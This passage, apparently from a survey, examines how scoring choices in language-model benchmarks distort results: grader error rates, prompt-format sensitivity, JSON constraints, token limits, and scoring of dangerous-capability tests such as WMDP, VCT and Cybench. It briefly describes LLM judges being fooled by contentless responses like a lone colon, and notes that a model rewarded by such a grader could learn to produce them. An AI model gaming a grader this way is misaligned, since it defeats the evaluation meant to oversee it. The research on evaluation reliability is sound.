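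A high agreement rate can mislead when most of the answers are wrong. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, JudgeLM 33B agreed with the labels 80.1% of the time. The models being graded solved 19.8% of these problems on average, so a program that marked everything wrong would have reached 80.2%. Evaluators need separate error rates for right and wrong answers to tell a competent grader from one that rejects nearly everything.

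Graders can also be too lenient. In the EuroLLM comparison, the graders' scores were above the human score in six of the twelve rows and below it in three, by 2 points at most. As with extractors, even a low rate of false credit matters on a hard benchmark.

Some disagreements between automated graders and people come from ambiguous answers or human error. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 cases in which Nemotron and a human annotator disagreed. In a third of them, the answer was ambiguous and either verdict was reasonable. Another 22% involved long responses that the model had trouble grading because they contained several valid steps or partial answers. Simple reading errors by people accounted for 19%, and reading errors by the model for 17%.

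Language-model graders can also give credit to responses that contain no answer. In 2025, Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that graders with access to the key often accepted a response consisting only of a colon, or of an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". If developers use such a grader to reward a model during training, the model can learn to produce these responses instead of solving the problem. An exact-match rule would reject such responses.

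## Prompt format and generation limits

A prompt can ask the same question with a colon or a dash after each label, with the options in a different order, or with a request to answer in JSON, a structured text format. None of these changes affects which answer is right, but each can change the score, because the model may answer differently or give the same answer in a form that the scorer can't read.

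Let e be the extraction rate and c the accuracy among readable responses. If unreadable responses count as wrong,

accuracy = e · c

Suppose a model scores 78.4% with a plain prompt (e₁ = 0.98, c₁ = 0.80) and 53.2% with a prompt that requires JSON (e₂ = 0.70, c₂ = 0.76). The loss of 25.2 points splits into a part from each factor:

(e₂ − e₁) · (c₁ + c₂)/2 = −0.28 × 0.78 = −21.8 points

(c₂ − c₁) · (e₁ + e₂)/2 = −0.04 × 0.84 = −3.4 points

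Most of the loss therefore comes from unreadable responses. This calculation is a rough check that needs only the two scores and the number of unreadable responses. A wrong extraction counts as readable, so it lowers c just as a wrong answer from the model would. The value of c can also change when the two prompts produce unreadable responses to different questions.

To measure accurately how much of a score difference comes from the model's answers and how much from the scorer, someone has to read both sets of responses in full, by hand or with a model grader. The difference that remains when every response is graded correctly comes from the model's answers, including random variation between runs, and the rest comes from the scorer.

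### Separators and spacing

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a prompt. One layout is `Passage: … || Answer: …`. The grammar can change the capitalization of "Passage", the characters after it and the string between the two fields. If the prompt lists options, it can also change their numbering and brackets, for example from (A) to [A]. The words stay the same. The spread of a model on a task is the difference between its best and worst accuracy over a set of layouts p₁, …, pₙ:

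spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ)

Testing every layout on every question would take a lot of computation. FormatSpread instead tests layouts on small batches of questions and uses the results so far to choose the next layout. It uses half its computing budget to search for the best layout and half to search for the worst.

With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. The largest difference, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Adding layouts cannot narrow a spread, so the figures from ten layouts are lower bounds. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove the effect. The layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, a second layout reversed the order, again by at least 2 points, about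 14% of the time.

The main results come from ranking the options by probability, so extraction failures can't explain these spreads, and the results don't show how much the models' written answers would have changed. Sclar and colleagues also scored written answers by checking whether the response began with the expected string, and found even larger spreads. Changed answers and extraction failures can both contribute to these larger spreads.

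### The Format Sensitivity Index

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured both accuracy and extraction rate on written answers. Each question appeared in five "wrappers", which asked for a bare answer, a JSON object, lines of named fields, the same kind of lines between delimiters, or reasoning followed by an answer. The Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is a model's highest accuracy on one benchmark across the five wrappers minus its lowest. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same difference in extraction rate, which Mehta calls parseability.

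Mehta tested four instruction-tuned models on 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, sampling five responses for each combination of question and wrapper. The table shows averages over the benchmarks.

| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's accuracy varied by an average of 76 points depending on the wrapper. The JSON prompt included an instruction not to use Markdown, but 85.3% of Phi-4's responses began with the marks that open a Markdown code block. Only 2.8% of its JSON responses were readable, which capped its score at 2.8%, and 0.7% were correct. Qwen-2.5-72B's extraction rate hardly changed, so its 2.4-point variation in accuracy came from differences in its answers, some of which may be due to random sampling.

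Mehta also ran a regression controlling for model, task and wrapper. Each extra point of parseability was associated with about 0.82 more points of accuracy. Much of this association follows from the scoring rule. If accuracy is e · c, raising e by one point while c stays fixed raises accuracy by c points, regardless of what made the responses readable.

Every response had a limit of 24 tokens, which is enough for a letter or a short JSON object but not for a worked solution to a GSM8K problem followed by an answer. Some unreadable responses may therefore have contained no answer, and the published figures don't separate these from responses whose answers the extractor missed.

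### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that researchers have mistaken the effects of rigid scoring for instability in the models. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates each, and compared conventional scoring with a model grader. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the model grader, its mean accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The paper also reports a range of 0.17 for the grader's scores, but that range is probably a misprint, because 12 values with a range of 0.17 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.

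The conventional method on this benchmark was log-likelihood scoring, so the comparison is between the model's option probabilities and its written answers, not just between rules for reading a response. The two can differ widely even under a single prompt, and some of the templates make a mismatch likely. One asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option", so a letter is an improbable first token. Eight templates label the options with letters and four with numbers. Hua and colleagues say only that the method scores the answer options, and they do not give the exact strings. If the harness scored letters under a template with numbered options, accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing would be unsurprising.

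Their results for MATH are a better test of text extraction, because both methods score written solutions there. The conventional scorer extracted the marked answer and checked it with algebra software. It was about as stable as the model grader, and model rankings under different templates agreed almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.959 and 0.965. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the conventional scorer counted overlapping words and gave "Fifty years" only half credit when the correct answer was "50 years". The model grader raised the average correlation there from 0.59 to 0.87. Rule-based scoring can therefore be stable across prompts, and much of the apparent sensitivity can come from crude rules.

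The choice of models also affects how stable the rankings look. Hua and colleagues could use log-likelihood scoring only on the four open models. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means every template gives the same ranking.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood, four models | Model grader, same four | Model grader, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
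| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On GPQA Diamond, a particularly difficult subset of GPQA, the grader's correlation is only 0.50 for the four open models. It rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, probably because they are far enough ahead that their positions are easy to reproduce.

The average score can also stay steady across templates while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's responses to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on only 52% of the questions. This share was higher on ARC-Challenge (86%) and OpenBookQA (80%), where the model knew more of the answers.

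Hua and colleagues' finding still matters for older results. When they repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a relative of the models in FormatSpread, its standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 under the model grader. Large spreads in option probabilities are therefore poor evidence that a chat model's written answers vary as much.

Larger format changes affect the answers themselves. When Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on questions in all four formats, the share it answered correctly in every format rose by about 7.5 percentage points, to 19.61%. Extra training on multiple-choice questions alone left consistency largely unchanged. Liu and colleagues used models to grade the answers, so rigid answer extraction can't explain much of the original inconsistency.

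### Option order, labels and worked examples

The order of the options gives a model clues unrelated to the question. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) introduces NonsenseQA, a test designed to isolate these clues. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of random words with four random options, one arbitrarily marked as correct. Without clues, a model should score about 25%.

In one study, researchers gave 13 open models five worked examples and moved the correct option to the same position in the examples and the test questions. If every example has C as its answer, a model can copy the pattern and choose C again. Some models had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS explicitly referred to the earlier answers in its written reasoning. Ordinary benchmarks mix the positions of correct answers, so the clue is usually much weaker, but a set of worked examples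 that has one position correct more often than the others can still favour a model that copies.

Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the option letters with identical dashes and asking the model to write out the full option. A separate model converts the answer and each option into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program picks the option most similar to the answer. On NonsenseQA, the models' median scores fell by 12.5 to 52 points, though some still scored around 50%. On ordinary benchmarks, the method cut the variance between option orders to about a third and lowered average accuracy only slightly.

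The labels can also lead a model to give an answer that doesn't match its reasoning. In one ARC question, Gemma-3-12B reasoned correctly but gave the wrong letter, and it answered correctly when it had to write out the option. The scorer was right to reject the letter, so the new format changed the model's response and didn't fix a scoring error. However, the new matching rule can return a choice even when the response never made one, because some option is always the most similar.

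### Required JSON

Researchers disagree about whether structured output makes models reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with prompts that asked for JSON, with "JSON mode" (an API setting that makes the output valid JSON), and with a two-step method in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer to the required format. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks, but JSON mode did better than free text on some classification tasks, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

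They concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause. On a task of joining the last letters of several names, only 0.15% of Llama-3-8B's JSON responses had parsing errors, but the model scored 38 points lower than it did with free text. Their figures for GSM8K are less uniform. The last column below is the JSON score divided by the share of readable responses, which assumes that both figures describe the same runs and that unreadable responses scored zero.

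| Model | Free text | JSON with specified fields | Unreadable JSON | Accuracy among readable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 49.3% | 0.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 48.9% | 22.8% | 63.3% |

Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points, more than half of them because of unreadable responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points although nearly all its responses were readable, so its answers must have changed. The order of the fields can cause such a change. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

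The company .txt, which makes structured-output software, published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt objected that the compared prompts differed in more than format. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama-3-8B told the model only that it "must use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields.

Kurt first re-scored the original free-text responses to one last-letter prompt. A strict regex gave 35%, the model extractor used by Tam and colleagues gave 57%, and a broader set of regexes gave 61%. The 26-point range comes entirely from parsing the same text differently. He wrote the broader patterns after looking at the responses the strict one had missed, so 61% isn't necessarily the most accurate figure.

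He then expanded the worked example from two names to four, to match the test questions, and generated new responses. The strict and broad regexes now gave 65% and 66%. The revised example seems to have made the model follow the requested wording, so the choice of regex barely affected the score.

With a new JSON prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 73% without format enforcement and 77% with it. The difference is six answers out of 150, so the result is weak evidence that enforcing JSON helps, but it does undermine the claim that JSON must harm reasoning. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a later blog post, accepts most of the rebuttal but does not accept the conclusion that structured output is harmless.

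Kurt's prompt also corrected the chat template. An instruction-tuned model learns to reply after a marker that opens its turn. If the harness leaves the marker out, the model may start by writing "assistant" before the JSON. A model grader would ignore the extra word, but a strict JSON parser would reject the whole response. A missing template can also change the answer itself, because the prompt no longer looks like the model's training conversations.

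### Separating the prompt from the constraint

Later studies distinguish requesting a format from enforcing it. In constrained decoding, the software blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the others. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions in four formats, including JSON and XML. A backup extractor handled responses that did not parse, and a model grader judged every mathematics response, so an answer could get credit even if its format was invalid.

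| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

The request alone lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. A scorer that rejected invalid responses would have made enforcement appear to raise accuracy. If valid and invalid responses were equally accurate, it would have reported about 32% for the request alone and 51% with enforcement, an apparent gain of 19 points.

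Most structured responses were shorter than the free-text ones, by a median of 162 tokens across all pairs, and answers changed most often where the lengths differed most. Letting the model answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no average loss when the prompt merely requested a format.

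Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a proof that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Let r be the reasoning that the model has already written and y the right answer in the required format, with T tokens. At step t, let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens. The probability of writing y under the constraint is

p(y | q, r) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

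Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the result is at least p(y | q, r). If the model would write the right answer in the right format with probability 0.60, and the product of the Zₜ is 0.80, enforcing the format raises that probability to 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The proof treats a right answer in the wrong format as an error, so part of the gain comes from making answers readable.

The guarantee also requires the same reasoning r in both cases. If the constraint applies while the model is still reasoning, it can change r and lead to a different answer. This may help explain a conflicting result on MATH-500. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) found that requesting structure lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while enforcing it lowered them by about 30 points for some models. The paper attributes the loss from enforcement to cases where the model assigns little probability to the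 permitted tokens, so the constraint pushes it towards text it would rarely write. The size of the loss thus seems to depend on the model, the format and when the constraint begins.

Enforcing a format can also produce a valid response with no real answer. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points because the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a plan to solve the problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the general risk for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema".

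A format with more parsing failures can still be more accurate. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured records. With the dataset's bracketed notation, 0.6% of Qwen3.5-0.8B's outputs failed to parse and 10.3% parsed but were wrong without any warning. With a notation that used ordinary words, 4.6% failed to parse and 4.5% were wrong without any warning. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with words, at 87.5% compared with 85.8%.

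### Answers cut off before extraction

Generation settings can remove an answer before the extractor receives the text. Let s be the share of responses that state an answer and d the share of those in which the extractor finds it. Leaving false matches aside, e = s · d, so

accuracy = s · d · c

Re-scoring with a better extractor can raise d, but only re-generation can raise s.

**Stop sequences.** Many harnesses end generation at a string such as a blank line, so that a base model can't write another question. If a chat model writes "Let's work through this step by step" and then a blank line, the harness stores only that sentence. If the stop sequence is the row of backticks that closes a code block, a response that opens with a code block ends before it has any content. Stop rules cut off decimals in DROP and long solutions in GSM8K in the same way.

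**Token limits.** If a model needs N tokens to reach its final answer and the limit is L, the answer survives only when N ≤ L. A prompt that asks for reasoning makes N larger. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without reasoning. With reasoning, it gets 85% right when it finishes, but a quarter of its responses reach the limit first. The measured score is

0.75 × 0.85 = 63.8%

so reasoning appears to cost 6 points. The limit usually affects hard questions most, because they tend to need longer solutions.

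Ahmed and colleagues set their generation limit at 1.25 times the longest correct output in each format, so it could not cut off a correct answer. When a benchmark allows free reasoning, correct outputs have no fixed maximum length, so the limit cannot be set this way. A limit of 1,000 tokens is ample for a direct answer but would probably cut off many of Qwen3-8B's responses on MMLU-Redux, which averaged well over that length.

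Some limits shorten the reasoning but leave room for the answer. Kurt's JSON format allowed at most 250 characters of reasoning and then required four letters. A model that runs out of space must still answer, so the limit can lower c while s stays at 100%.

**Unclosed reasoning sections.** Many reasoning models put their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and the harness or the server removes this section before extraction. If the model reaches its token limit before the closing marker, a server that returns reasoning and answer separately may return an empty answer. A harness that deletes only complete sections will leave the unfinished reasoning in place, and the extractor may then take an option letter mentioned there as the final answer. Some chat templates put the opening marker in the prompt, so it never appears in the response. A regex that looks for both markers will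 then fail to remove the reasoning even when it is complete.

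## How dangerous-capability benchmarks are scored

The tests that developers cite as evidence about dangerous capabilities use the same kinds of answers as other benchmarks: an option letter, a set of letters, a short text or an exact string. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses such tests to assess Code World Model (CWM), an openly released model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) uses them to assess what was then Amazon's most capable model.

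### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The published questions exclude sensitive information, so they measure hazardous knowledge only indirectly. There are 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and others on cybersecurity, all with four options.

A harness can score WMDP in the same ways as MMLU. With generative scoring, a few unreadable responses can matter because developers report small differences between models. Nova Premier scored 84% on the biology questions, 2 points more than its predecessor, Nova Pro. If a model answers 84% of questions correctly but 2.4% of its responses are unreadable and count as wrong, its score drops to 82%, which would erase a lead that size.

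Meta gives no human score for WMDP, so its readers can compare CWM only with other models.

### LAB-Bench and ProtocolQA

LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, adds an option stating that there is insufficient information to answer. A model that picks it declines the question. Coverage is the share of questions the model does answer, and precision is the share of those answers that are right, so

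accuracy = coverage × precision

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its coverage is 80%, its precision is 62.5% and its accuracy is 50%. If the harness records unreadable responses as declined questions, they lower coverage but do not change precision, unless they are more common on hard questions. If it records them as wrong answers, they lower precision.

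In ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, the model reads a published laboratory protocol with a deliberately added error and picks the change that would fix it. The experts who provided LAB-Bench's human baseline also answered multiple-choice questions, so they could guess and eliminate options too. Krishna and colleagues used 108 ProtocolQA questions and Meta used 82, so even two scores with the same name and format may not be comparable.

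OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA as short-answer questions for its own evaluations and had PhD scientists answer the new version, which gave it a human baseline in the same format. Removing the options also removes most of the benefit of guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among n options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

k + (1 − k)/n

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 47.5% on average. On an open-ended version, it would score about 30%, provided that the grader accepts every adequate answer. The main scoring failure also changes, from a missing answer letter to a grader rejecting a valid fix because its wording or level of detail differs from the key.

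Guessing also narrows the gap between models. On the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, Nova Premier scored 48% and Nova Pro scored 34%. If each question had four options and the models guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, they knew about 31% and 12% of the answers. BioLP-Bench asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and a model grades their open-ended answers. Nova Premier scored 23% on it and Nova Pro scored 10%. The similarity between these scores and the ones corrected for guessing may be partly a coincidence, since the questions are different, but both pairs suggest a larger relative improvement than the original multiple-choice scores do.

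### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well models can help with practical problems in virology experiments. Its questions are multiple-response, and a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement from a list and no false ones.

If a question has five statements and a model judges each correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it gets the whole question right 33% of the time. Random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time. Experts are scored by the same rule, which explains why their baseline is only about 22%. An expert who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would score 22%. A model that beats this baseline therefore does not necessarily know several times as much as someone who scores 10%.

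An extractor written for ordinary multiple-choice tests will score every correct multi-letter selection as zero if it keeps only one letter from an answer such as "A, C and E". Models can also give only one letter themselves. Berriche and colleagues found that eight models did this on 10% to 33% of the 927 questions with several right options in SecEval, a cybersecurity test. The general instructions asked for the correct answers, but the wording of some questions suggested that there was only one.

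Meta developed a biology test, the BioKnowledge Proxy, with questions in both formats. The questions cover laboratory work with less harmful organisms that resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | 200 questions with one right option | 100 questions with several |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 42.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 71.1% | 35.2% |
| CWM | 69.5% | 28.7% |

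CWM trails Llama 4 Maverick by 2 points in the first column and by 12 in the second. The format may not account for all of the increase, because the columns contain different questions and the 95% confidence intervals in the second column extend 7.5 to 9 points either way. Still, a reader who saw only the first column would think the models were much closer than a reader who saw only the second would.

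Meta tested CWM on the 101 text-only questions from VCT. The model scored 23.8%, compared with a human baseline of 22.0%. Meta's report labels the format as multiple-response but does not state how partly correct selections were scored or whether the experts in the human baseline answered the same 101 questions.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and find a secret string called the flag. The scorer compares the submitted string with the correct flag. A model is very unlikely to guess a flag, so this method almost never gives false credit. But it can easily miss a success, because a model that finds the flag can score zero if it submits the flag without the required wrapper or only mentions it in its notes.

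Meta tested four models on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions. Each model worked in a simple scaffold with two tools. It had to call the tools and submit its answer by writing specially marked code blocks. The instructions prohibited the model's built-in format for calling tools, so a model that used that format anyway could fail a task before its hacking ability was tested.

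Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes per task, and one success was enough. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Pass@10 is the probability that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, pass@10 is 40%. If format failures spoil half of all attempts, including half of the successful ones, p falls to 0.025 and pass@10 to 22%. On an easier task with p = 0.60, the same failure rate lowers pass@10 only from nearly 100% to 97%. Repeated attempts therefore hide intermittent format failures on easy tasks, but not on tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

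Krishna and colleagues also used 40 public CTF tasks but counted those solved in a single response. Meta allowed ten attempts per task, so the two studies' solve rates aren't directly comparable.

A zero on a capture-the-flag (CTF) task doesn't show why the model failed. In one task, Nova Premier found a way past a restriction on loading data, but Amazon's content filter stopped it before it wrote the final attack. In several others, it described a suitable method but never carried it out. Krishna and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training, but a lack of skill could explain it just as well, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Meta saw similar "soft refusals" from gpt-oss-120b, which sometimes gave general advice instead of attacking the target.

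Cybench has no human success rate to compare with these scores. It rates each task's difficulty by how quickly people solved it in competition, but that difficulty ranking doesn't always hold for models. Llama 4 Maverick solved 12.5% of the hard tasks and none of the medium ones.

The same attempts can score differently under partial credit. Meta also had the models attack ten practice machines from Hack The Box, an online training platform. No model took over any of them, so all four scored zero. With credit for intermediate steps, their averages ranged from 41.0% for CWM to 54.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. But when a model failed a step, the evaluators gave it that step's result and let it continue, so these percentages don't show how far the models would have got alone.

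### Shortcut-resistant and cloze versions of WMDP

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests whether developers can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of an open model by filtering its training data. Success means a low score on WMDP's biology questions, so marking correct answers wrong because of their format would make the filtering look more effective than it is.

Clues in the options cause the opposite problem, because a model can use them to pick the right answer without knowing any virology. If it can solve 30% of the questions this way and guesses on the rest, its expected score is 47.5% by the formula given for ProtocolQA, almost twice the 25% expected from guessing alone. The model could therefore score far above chance even if filtering had removed all the relevant knowledge.

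*Deep Ignorance* reports two versions of the test separately. The "robust" version keeps the multiple-choice format but leaves out questions that models can answer through shortcuts. The cloze version hides the options, so the model can't compare them. If filtering the training data lowered only the multiple-choice score, the model might have become worse at answering by letter. A fall in both scores is better evidence that it has lost the knowledge.

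The study compares these results with scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and other general tests, to check that filtering hasn't simply made the model worse at everything. Filtering in several stages usually harmed general knowledge less than filtering in one stage, but was slightly less effective on the WMDP questions.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues measured how much such scoring choices matter by running 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. Two models were commercial (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were general-purpose open models, and four were open models specialized in cybersecurity. The researchers reconstructed each benchmark's pipeline from its paper and code, then looked for features that could change a score without any change in the model's capability. Where possible, they altered one setting at a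 time.

They found 15 such failure modes, spread over all five stages of the pipeline. Every benchmark had at least two.

| Stage | Failure mode | Affected | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Narrow range of skills | 5 benchmarks | Over 95% of questions of one type |
| Dataset | Wrong keys | 7 benchmarks | 238 errors among 998 suspect keys |
| Prompt | Placeholder confuses the model | 4 models | 90.9 points* |
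| Prompt | Instructions conflict with the question | 8 models | One letter given on 33.0% of multi-answer questions |
| Prompt | Template doesn't suit the model | 1 model | 48 points* |
| Inference | Stop sequence removes the answer | 1 model | 85.9 points |
| Inference | Token limit too low | 1 model | 81.1 points |
| Inference | Paper and code use different sampling settings | 1 model | 40 points |
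| Extraction and scoring | Extractors disagree | 8 models | 79.7 points |
| Extraction and scoring | Unreadable responses dropped | 3 benchmarks | 99.8 points |
| Extraction and scoring | One metric rises with quality, another falls | 10 models | 5 ranks |
| Extraction and scoring | Worked examples or reasoning change the score | 10 models | 40 points |
| Aggregation | Log-likelihood and generative scores differ | 8 models | 40.9 points |
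| Aggregation | Tasks give credit by different rules | 10 models | 70 points |
| Aggregation | Scores with different denominators compared | 2 benchmarks | 90.5 points |

Asterisks mark estimates. Each estimate is the difference between the affected model's score and the median score of the unaffected models, so it may include some real difference in ability.

RedSage-Bench, the largest of the eight benchmarks, stops generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts its responses with reasoning that contains a line break, so the harness stored an empty response to every question and the model scored 0.0%. The score rose to 85.9% after the researchers removed the stop sequence, raised the token limit and deleted the completed reasoning before extracting the answer.

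SecEval limits answers to five tokens, enough for a few letters. The service the researchers used to run GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation code saved the error messages as if they were answers and searched them for the letters A to D. A few matched the answer key by accident, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

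CyberMetric tells the model to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X is a placeholder. Foundation-Sec, one of the specialized models, returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions, and Gemma-4 mostly repeated the placeholder. Both scored below 5%. After the researchers replaced the placeholder and used their own harness, the two models scored 85.2% and 95.2%, respectively.

**Dropped responses.** Gemma-4 scored 100% on a task matching software flaws to their types when the scoring counted only its two valid answers out of 1,000 responses. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. With a working prompt and a consistent grader, it scored 70.9%, so neither way of counting had given an accurate score. Dropping invalid responses also gave Primus-Nemotron 100% on part of another benchmark, SECURE, where it answered 9.4% of all the questions correctly.

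RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores from the same responses, using different answer extractors, and doesn't mark any of them as official. Primus-Merged often gave the right letter and then continued in prose, so it scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Across the eight affected models, however, the median difference between extractors was 1.3 points.

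On RedSage-Bench, switching between log-likelihood and generative scoring reversed the ranking of two models. The last row uses the researchers' own harness, and its figures are averages over the benchmark's five tasks.

| Scoring method | Gemma-4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| Generative, with a regex | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| Generative, standard harness | 86.9% | 87.3% |

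Qwen3.6 led the other model by 40 points under one method and trailed it by 27 under the other, but the two models scored almost the same under the standard harness. The researchers had already removed the newline stop sequence, so these figures exclude its effect.

Most of the effects in the table are extreme cases. The figures for the stop sequence, the token limit and the sampling settings each come from a single model. The largest gap between credit rules, 70 points, comes from two benchmarks that ask different questions about who was behind an attack, so it partly reflects a difference in difficulty. On the same responses, giving credit for naming a related group raised a score by at most 30 points.

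The researchers checked questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. About 24% of those keys were wrong, but this is weak evidence about the keys for the other questions.

### Rankings under a standard harness

Berriche and colleagues then ran all the models through one harness with consistent settings and used GPT-5.4 to read and grade the answers. Nine of the 10 models, all but GPT-5.4, moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

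Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks. On MMLU's computer-security questions, all four specialized models fell three to seven places, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the others. Someone who chose a specialized security model by its original score on the MMLU questions might have picked one that did worse than several general-purpose models under the new harness.

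The large shifts were not due to chance in the choice of benchmark questions. When the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not repeat the model runs, so this test doesn't account for random variation in the responses.

The new harness changed prompts and token limits as well as extraction, so some of the shifts come from the models giving different answers. Some of the "original" rankings are also unofficial. SecBench's creators released no prompt, token limit or extractor, so the researchers supplied all three for the original pipeline. For the MMLU questions, they based the original ranking on generated answers, although MMLU's own code compares the probabilities of the answer options.

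A further concern is that GPT-5.4, the grader, was also one of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the stored responses of the other nine models on 22 tasks and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts. People checked 120 particularly difficult cases and found that GPT-5.4 had graded 113 correctly. The grader is therefore unlikely to explain shifts of several places. The researchers describe their harness as a diagnostic tool, not the one correct way to score these tests. The effect sizes apply only to these benchmarks. Token limits and stop sequences can cause the same failures in biology or chemistry tests, but the audit did not measure how often.

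### Knowledge tests and attack capability

Most of the questions in the audit test what a model knows about security. In four of the benchmarks, which together supply 31,261 of the 48,662 questions, more than 95% ask the model to recall a fact or procedure. The other benchmarks include analytical questions, such as rating the severity of a flaw from its description. None of the questions require the model to break into a system, so even if the answers are scored without error, the result does not prove that the model could carry out an attack.

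Meta's results show how far knowledge and practice can diverge.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity questions | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 |
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 |

The model with the highest knowledge score solved the fewest practical tasks, and the one with the lowest solved the most. A difference of four tasks out of 40 is too small to establish an inverse relationship, but the knowledge scores would have predicted the practical scores poorly. Nova Premier likewise did better than Nova Pro on cybersecurity questions but did not solve more CTF tasks. Its content filters and safety training may have lowered its CTF score.

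### Cut-offs and comparisons in developers' reports

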